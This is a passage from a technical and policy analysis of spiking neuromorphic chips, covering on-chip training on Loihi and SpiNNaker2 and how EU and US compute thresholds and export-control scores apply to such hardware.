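Conversion also needs less training than it used to. For SpikingBrain2.0, Pan and colleagues used 14 billion tokens of continued training, less than a tenth as many as before. Converting the language model took about 4,656 hours in total on A100 GPUs. In the first stage, the new model learned to match the original's predictions and attention-layer outputs. After three billion tokens, it scored 69.9% on MMLU, compared with 72.5% for the original.

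### Backpropagation on Loihi

Training on a neuromorphic chip is harder because each core can see only its own memory and the messages that reach it. Chip designers therefore favour local learning rules, which change a weight using only information available at the two ends of its connection. A typical rule is

change in weight = −η × a × d

where a is the activity of the sending neuron, d is an error signal at the receiving neuron and η sets the size of the correction. The difficulty is to get the right error signal to each neuron at the right moment. Connections on these chips run one way, so errors can't simply travel back along them.

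*The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2021) describes how to run backpropagation on the first Loihi using a ring of 12 extra neurons that passes around a single spike. When a ring neuron spikes, it brings certain layers close to their thresholds, so that only those layers can respond in that time step. The spike goes around the ring once for each training image.

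- In steps 1 to 3, the image passes through the network.
- In step 4, a separate layer compares the output with the correct answer.
- In steps 5 and 7, the error reaches the output layer and then, through a reversed copy of the weights, the hidden layer. The connections adjust themselves as it arrives.
- In steps 9 and 11, the circuit applies the corrections of the opposite sign, because Loihi's spikes can't be negative.

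The network had 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and filled 81 of Loihi's cores. After 60 passes through the MNIST training digits, it classified 95.7% of the test images correctly. Training took 1.48 milliseconds and 0.65 millijoules per image, so all 60 passes, or 3.6 million images, would take about an hour and a half and use less than one watt-hour.

Renner and colleagues describe this as the first complete spiking implementation of backpropagation on a chip, without a computer in the training loop. The BrainScaleS-2 experiment with the same digits used a conventional computer to calculate the weight changes. But the learning circuit used much more energy than the network it trained. A reduced version that could only classify images used about 240 times less energy per image, excluding the chip's background power.

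Researchers have also tried harder tasks on Loihi. *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor* (Shrestha, Fang and colleagues, 2021) used a spiking form of backpropagation with local updates to learn from small photographs and radar images as well as digits.

### Event-based gradients on SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker2's cores run ordinary programs, so researchers can write a learning algorithm as code instead of building it out of neurons. One such algorithm, EventProp, calculates exact gradients by sending errors backwards only at the times when neurons spiked. It uses far less memory than ordinary backpropagation through time because it doesn't store the state of every neuron at every step.

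*Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* describes a test of a network with 5 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. The network learned to classify points by their location in one of three regions of a yin-yang symbol, using 5,000 examples of 28 time steps each. It was about as accurate on the chip as in a simulation on a conventional computer. The chip approximated EventProp's continuous equations with discrete time steps, and the resulting errors build up in deeper networks.

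The backward messages in this test carry signed floating-point numbers, unlike ordinary spikes, so the receiving core has to multiply them by weights, as with graded spikes.

| Hardware | Task | Weights | Time per training example | Energy per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi | handwritten digits | 164,000 | 1.48 ms | 0.65 mJ |
| SpiNNaker2 | yin-yang symbol | 960 | 61 ms | about 27 mJ |
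| RTX 4070 GPU | yin-yang symbol | 960 | 6.6 ms | about 89 mJ |

The GPU was nine times as fast as SpiNNaker2 but used over three times as much energy. Most of the GPU was idle, as in the earlier tests with one input at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger models.

*Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* reports that researchers had already run e-prop, a version of the forward method, on a SpiNNaker2 prototype built from a field-programmable gate array. Each connection keeps a running record of how it has recently influenced its neuron, and a shared error signal turns that record into a weight change. E-prop does not need to send errors back through the layers, but it may work less well in larger networks as a result.

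### The distance to a language model

By the same formula, the Loihi experiment took about 3.5 × 10¹² operations. SpikingBrain-7B's continued training took 1.8 billion times as many, and training its base model took about 200 billion times as many. At the speed of the experiment, one Loihi chip would need roughly 300,000 years for the continued training alone, and a thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need 300 years. A newer chip and a better program would shorten this considerably, but not by enough to train a language model in practice.

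Memory is another obstacle. For each weight, a common training method stores the weight itself, its latest gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, training a model with 7 billion weights takes 112 GB, more than four times the memory of Hala Point.

Neither limit is as severe for the largest SpiNNaker2 machine. Its external memory could hold the training data for far larger models. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports a peak of 5.8 TOPS for the MAC arrays on one chip at the default clock of 300 MHz. (At that clock, the arrays' export score would be 47 instead of the 62 calculated earlier for 400 MHz.) At that peak, 35,000 chips would take about six weeks to perform as many operations as Qwen2.5-7B's training required. However, training normally needs more than eight bits, and the arrays run at a quarter of the speed at 16 bits. The machine would also be training an ordinary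 network with ordinary MACs. The EventProp test used one chip and only the 128 KB of memory inside each core, so no one has yet shown spike-based training near this scale.

### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can still argue that its model poses no such risks.

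The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment that involves floating-point numbers, so an addition counts even without a multiplication. A spike that adds a floating-point weight to a neuron's potential uses one operation, compared with two for a MAC. On a literal reading, integer additions don't count. Loihi's weights are integers, so a model of any size trained entirely on Loihi with Renner and colleagues' method could have a total of zero floating-point operations. On SpiNNaker2, EventProp's floating-point error messages would count.

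The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have no separate rule for spikes, so they don't settle this. They let developers estimate the total either from the hardware, using the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the share of that peak achieved, or from the structure of the model. For an ordinary transformer, the estimate from the model's structure gives the same formula of six operations per weight and token. The hardware estimate would be risky for a spiking machine, since an advertised speed may include operations that the machine skips.

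For models like SpikingBrain, it matters more whether the total includes the base model. The word "cumulative" suggests that it does, and the Act's introductory text lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as activities to include. Counted this way, SpikingBrain-7B's training total is about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenth of the threshold. Without the base model, it would be less than a thousandth of the threshold.

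Under the non-binding guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. SpikingBrain's conversion used 0.8%. If a company converted a model this way after it had taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the result would still be above the threshold, but the duties would probably stay with the original developer.

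Direct training would reach the threshold much sooner. A spiking model with 7 billion weights, no larger than Qwen2.5-7B, would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train on GPUs over 15 time steps with Qwen's 18 trillion tokens, so its developer would face the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold as technology improves.

### The US thresholds

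No federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above that level, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of closed models above the same level.

State law has kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", which would cover a spiking chip's integer additions. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The California act counts both the original training run and later modifications, so it leaves less doubt than the EU text about whether a converted model's total includes the training of its base model. The threshold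 is about 130 times the total computation used to train Qwen2.5-7B or any of its spiking descendants.

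## Whether a capable spiking processor would escape control

A powerful spiking chip could escape the US export rule if officials had no way to score it, or if its correct score fell below the cut-offs. Kashif and colleagues argue mainly that the scoring fails. Regulators use a count of floating-point operations to measure what an AI system can do, but a neuromorphic chip works only when events arrive and may perform few such operations. They warn that rules built on compute thresholds "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips", and that countries would then regulate the same capability unevenly. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion weights faster than an H100 and used far less energy per token.

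### NorthPole against one H100

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) report the measurements in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*. They put 16 NorthPole cards, each with one chip, in a single server.

| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users served at once | 28 | 1 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 28,356 | 406 |
| Milliseconds per token for each user | 0.99 | 2.46 |
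| Power in watts | 672 | 700 |
| Tokens per joule | 42 | 0.58 |

The comparison of delay is reasonable, if one accepts 16 cards against one. Each NorthPole user gets text about 2.5 times as fast.

The 73-fold difference in energy is much weaker evidence, because the GPU was serving only one user. If the H100 had served 28 users without slowing down, it would have generated about 11,400 tokens per second, or 16 per joule, and NorthPole's advantage would have been 2.6-fold. A real H100 would slow down somewhat, so a fair figure lies between 2.6 and 73. The 700-watt figure for the H100 may also be too high. In the earlier comparison with Loihi 2, an H100 generating text for one user drew only about 130 watts, though it was producing far fewer tokens.

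Kashif and colleagues add that NorthPole, judging by its "synaptic events", appears to perform about 100 times fewer operations than an H100. But both machines ran a model with 3 billion weights, which takes roughly 3 billion MACs per token on either.

### NorthPole has an ordinary score

NorthPole isn't event-driven. Akopyan, who led the chip's design team, lists "stall-free, deterministic control" among its design principles in *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (2024) and describes hand-crafted wiring for its clock. Kashif and colleagues say neuromorphic architectures learn while they run, but NorthPole doesn't. IBM trains the models elsewhere and loads the finished weights.

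NorthPole is commonly mistaken for a spiking chip. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) also lists it as one. But The Next Platform, a trade publication, wrote that NorthPole looked more like the non-spiking AI chips of Graphcore, SambaNova and Cerebras than like TrueNorth, IBM's earlier spiking chip.

IBM also publishes the figures needed for an export score. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of a 288-card rack, and the table lists this speed divided by 288.

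| Bit length | Operations per core per cycle | Rack, in thousands of TOPS | One chip, in TOPS | Chip's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 60 | 208 | 1,667 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 115 | 399 | 1,597 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 230 | 799 | 1,597 |

The eight-bit speed should be half the four-bit speed, so IBM probably rounded 57.5 up to 60. With either figure, NorthPole scores about 1,600, almost exactly the lowest cut-off. The chip measures about 800 mm² and GlobalFoundries makes it on a 12 nm process, so its density is about 2. At that density, a data-centre chip must score at least 2,400 to enter the lower tier, so NorthPole stays outside it.

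This assumes that IBM counts a MAC as two operations. If IBM counted it as one, the score would double to about 3,200 and the density to 4, which would put NorthPole in the lower tier. The chip also handles 16-bit floating-point numbers, which could raise the score, but they would have to add about 800 points to change the result.

So the rule does capture NorthPole. The 16 cards in the test have a combined score of about 25,600, more than the H100's 16,000.

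Kashif and colleagues also treat the 2023 US executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule as in force when they were not. The chip score in entry 3A090 remained in force. It counts MACs in any number format, so avoiding floating-point numbers doesn't lower a chip's score.

### A low score can still be useful

Their conclusion still holds for NorthPole, but for a different reason. Each card falls below the 3A090 cut-offs, which apply to separate cards individually, so a data centre could fill a rack with them without any card being controlled under that entry. Together the cards generate text quickly because all the model's weights stay on the chips. Each chip can read its own memory at 13 terabytes per second, about four times as fast as an H100 reads its external memory.

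This approach needs a lot of hardware. According to DeBole and colleagues, a model with 8 billion weights takes 84 cards, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would take 440 cards in two racks. Those 440 cards have a combined score of about 700,000, equal to that of 44 H100s. At four bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB and would fit in the memory of one H100.

A spiking chip with local memory could escape control in the same way, by a wider margin. By the earlier estimate, it would need a score of about 55 to match an H100 generating text for a single user with SpikingBrain-7B. Matching a fully used H100 would take a score of about 18,000, which is far inside the upper tier if officials count each synaptic operation as a MAC. Entry 3A090 names neural processors, so the maker's only argument against control would be that an addition isn't a MAC.

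### What a chip factory must presume

Factories face a separate test that doesn't depend on how anyone counts spikes. A factory often can't check the speed of a chip it has to classify, because contracts may stop it from examining the design and the customer may lie. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore introduced a presumption based on facts that the factory and the packaging company can verify. If a chip uses a process of 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors, the company that makes or packages it must presume, before shipping it, that it belongs in the upper tier and is meant for data centres.

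The company can overcome the presumption with either of two kinds of evidence.

- An approved designer states that the chip's score and density are below the upper tier. Intel and IBM are both on the approved list. Other designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries can qualify temporarily as "authorized" designers.
- The factory confirms that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It must do the packaging itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, or leave both the packaging and the confirmation to an approved company. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that large GPUs use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The rule gives no figure for 2028.)

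One paragraph of the rule reverses the test and requires factories to presume control when the count is *below* 30 billion. The bureau's explanation uses "exceeding", and the two exemptions make sense only with that wording.

The presumption was still in force in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) only moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December.

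A factory can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the highest transistor density the process allows. In close cases, it can use the design file instead. Loihi 2 has 2.3 billion transistors on 31 mm², or about 74 million per square millimetre. A die that small would reach 30 billion only if the process allowed 13 times that density. At Loihi 2's actual density, the imaginary 800 mm² version would have about 59 billion transistors.

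| Chip | Process | Transistors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | 2.3 billion | the count is low enough to overcome the presumption |
| 800 mm² version of Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | about 59 billion | only a statement from an approved or authorized designer can overcome it |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 22 billion | the actual count is low enough, as is IBM's datasheet |
| SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic | 22 nm and 28 nm | irrelevant | the presumption doesn't apply |

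Intel could use its own datasheet to show that the 800 mm² chip isn't controlled, which would again raise the question of which of the chip's two speeds to use. A company headquartered in China can't become an approved or authorized designer, so if it ordered the same chip from a factory in Taiwan, the factory would have to treat the chip as controlled even if its true score were 136.

For large spiking chips, the presumption closes most of the gap that Kashif and colleagues describe, but it does little about small ones. Thirty billion transistors are enough for 13 copies of Loihi 2, and about 32 chips with that many transistors could hold 7 billion eight-bit weights. The test is also too broad. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that it affects chips other than advanced AI chips, because a transistor count does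 not show what the transistors do.

### Chips that never cross a border

Tianjic and Darwin, the chip family used in Darwin Monkey, are Chinese designs. If a Chinese factory makes such a chip and a Chinese laboratory uses it, nobody exports it, so its score has no legal effect. The score matters only when the chip comes from a factory outside China that depends on US technology, because a chip that reaches the thresholds then needs a licence to be shipped to China.

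The United States can restrict the tools and suppliers of a factory inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls equipment for making advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The bureau can also put a company on the Entity List, which imposes licence requirements on named organizations regardless of a chip's performance score. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that the second Trump administration kept adding Chinese chip and AI companies to the list, including a group in March 2025.

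The memory control wouldn't affect a spiking chip like Tianjic, which keeps its weights in its own cores. The equipment controls mainly cover processes newer than the 28 nm process Tianjic uses. A newer process does allow denser memory. Loihi 2, which uses one, has more than three times as much memory per square millimetre as Tianjic, although some of that difference comes from the design.

Even at 28 nm, a factory could easily make enough chips to hold a large model. About 2,000 Tianjic chips could hold 7 billion eight-bit weights, and they would cover less than half of a standard 300 mm wafer. A trillion weights would take about 286,000 chips, or some 58 wafers before defects and waste. The hard part would be getting 286,000 chips to exchange messages fast enough to run one model, but the largest published Tianjic board has only 25. Chinese engineers would face the same problem with non-spiking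 chips that keep their weights on the die, so spikes give them no particular advantage in getting around the controls.

### Rating chips by synaptic operations

A small change to the US formula would settle whether an addition counts:

score = 2 × peak synaptic operations per second, in trillions × width of the weights in bits

Loihi 2 would score 5.3, as before. To reach 1,600 with eight-bit weights, a chip would need a peak rate of 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, about 300 times Loihi 2's.

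The maker would have to state the peak, as it does now for MACs, and a laboratory could check it with a fully connected test network in which every neuron spikes. The test would reveal whether an advertised speed includes skipped operations, but the factory couldn't run it before making the chip.

Regulators could also use counters on the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations and memory accesses, which regulators could adapt. A spiking chip could have a similar counter beside each core's weight memory. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them. A more secure proposal uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Putting one in every neuron core of Loihi 2 would add about 5 million transistors, or 0.2% of the chip,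 but nobody has built a working prototype for any chip. Counters also record past use rather than a chip's capability, so they suit limits on training better than limits on exports.

The formula could understate what a chip can do. With two-bit weights, the same circuits running at the same rate would score a quarter as much, yet a language model can work reasonably well with two-bit weights. Graded spikes can have more bits than the weights, so the formula should use the larger of the two bit widths, as the US rule does for MACs. The score would also leave out neuron updates and memory speed, and memory speed explains most of NorthPole's performance.

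The present cut-offs would not restrict harmless devices. A chip with a score of about 0.001 could run the spiking keyword recognizer from the NeuroBench test. Regulators might want a lower cut-off for spiking chips to allow for sparse activity. If they divided the 1,600 cut-off by 100, the new limit would be 16. SpiNNaker2, which scores 62, would exceed it, and Loihi 2 might too on a generous count. Both are mainly research chips, and neither comes close to the performance of a data-centre GPU on a large model.

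### Rating chips by energy or delay

Kashif and colleagues propose that makers of chips for small devices publish the energy needed for one answer on a standard benchmark. The proposal is a sensible way to inform buyers, and NeuroBench already measures this energy, but the figure would work badly as a threshold for control.

Kashif and colleagues compare about 0.0025 millijoules for classifying a handwritten digit on Loihi 2 with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. For the Loihi 2 figure they cite an experiment by Renner and colleagues, which ran on the first Loihi, and the figure leaves out the chip's background power. Even if 0.0025 millijoules were the full amount, ranking chips by energy per answer would put a chip that can't hold a modern language model thousands of times above one that can. A rule that restricted chips below some energy per answer would first restrict the devices that use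 the least energy, such as hearing aids, camera sensors and the implantable heart monitors that Kashif and colleagues mention.

A regulator could avoid this by using a large language model as the benchmark, since small devices couldn't run it. A laboratory would then need the complete machine, its software and an agreed number of users, and the results would depend heavily on those choices. The 3-billion-parameter model generated 42 tokens per joule, counting only the energy used by the NorthPole cards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DeBole and colleagues report a delay of 2.8 milliseconds per token when a rack drawing 30 kilowatts runs three copies, each serving 28 users. That is about one token per joule, including the energy used by the servers. The model's larger size explains only part of the difference.

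Delay is just as sensitive to software. An H100 generated about 13 tokens per second with a 370-million-weight model in the Loihi 2 comparison, but 406 per second with a model eight times as large in IBM's comparison. A maker could stay on the permitted side of a limit by submitting slow software. If the benchmark were a small task, a limit on delay would also cover devices that have to respond quickly to be safe or useful, such as a brain implant that updates its output 250 times a second.

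Data centres already meter their power, and Ansari notes that inspectors could convert a site's power use into an approximate number of operations, but that nobody has published how often this method would raise false alarms. With spiking machines, inspectors could also miss some of the work being done. If a machine used a tenth of the usual energy per operation, the usual conversion would underestimate its work tenfold. Another signal that Ansari describes, the share of MACs among all the instructions a processor runs, could miss a network of all-or-nothing spikes because most of its work is addition. The warning from Kashif and colleagues is more convincing for this kind of monitoring than for export scores, although no spiking machine yet does enough AI work to test it.

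They also suggest tracking the share of a chip's weights that have changed since the last check, to detect models that keep learning after approval. The chip would have to report the changes, so an inspector would need to trust its maker. The share also doesn't measure how large the changes are. A hearing aid adapting to its owner could therefore trigger an alarm, while a few well-chosen changes to a large model might not.
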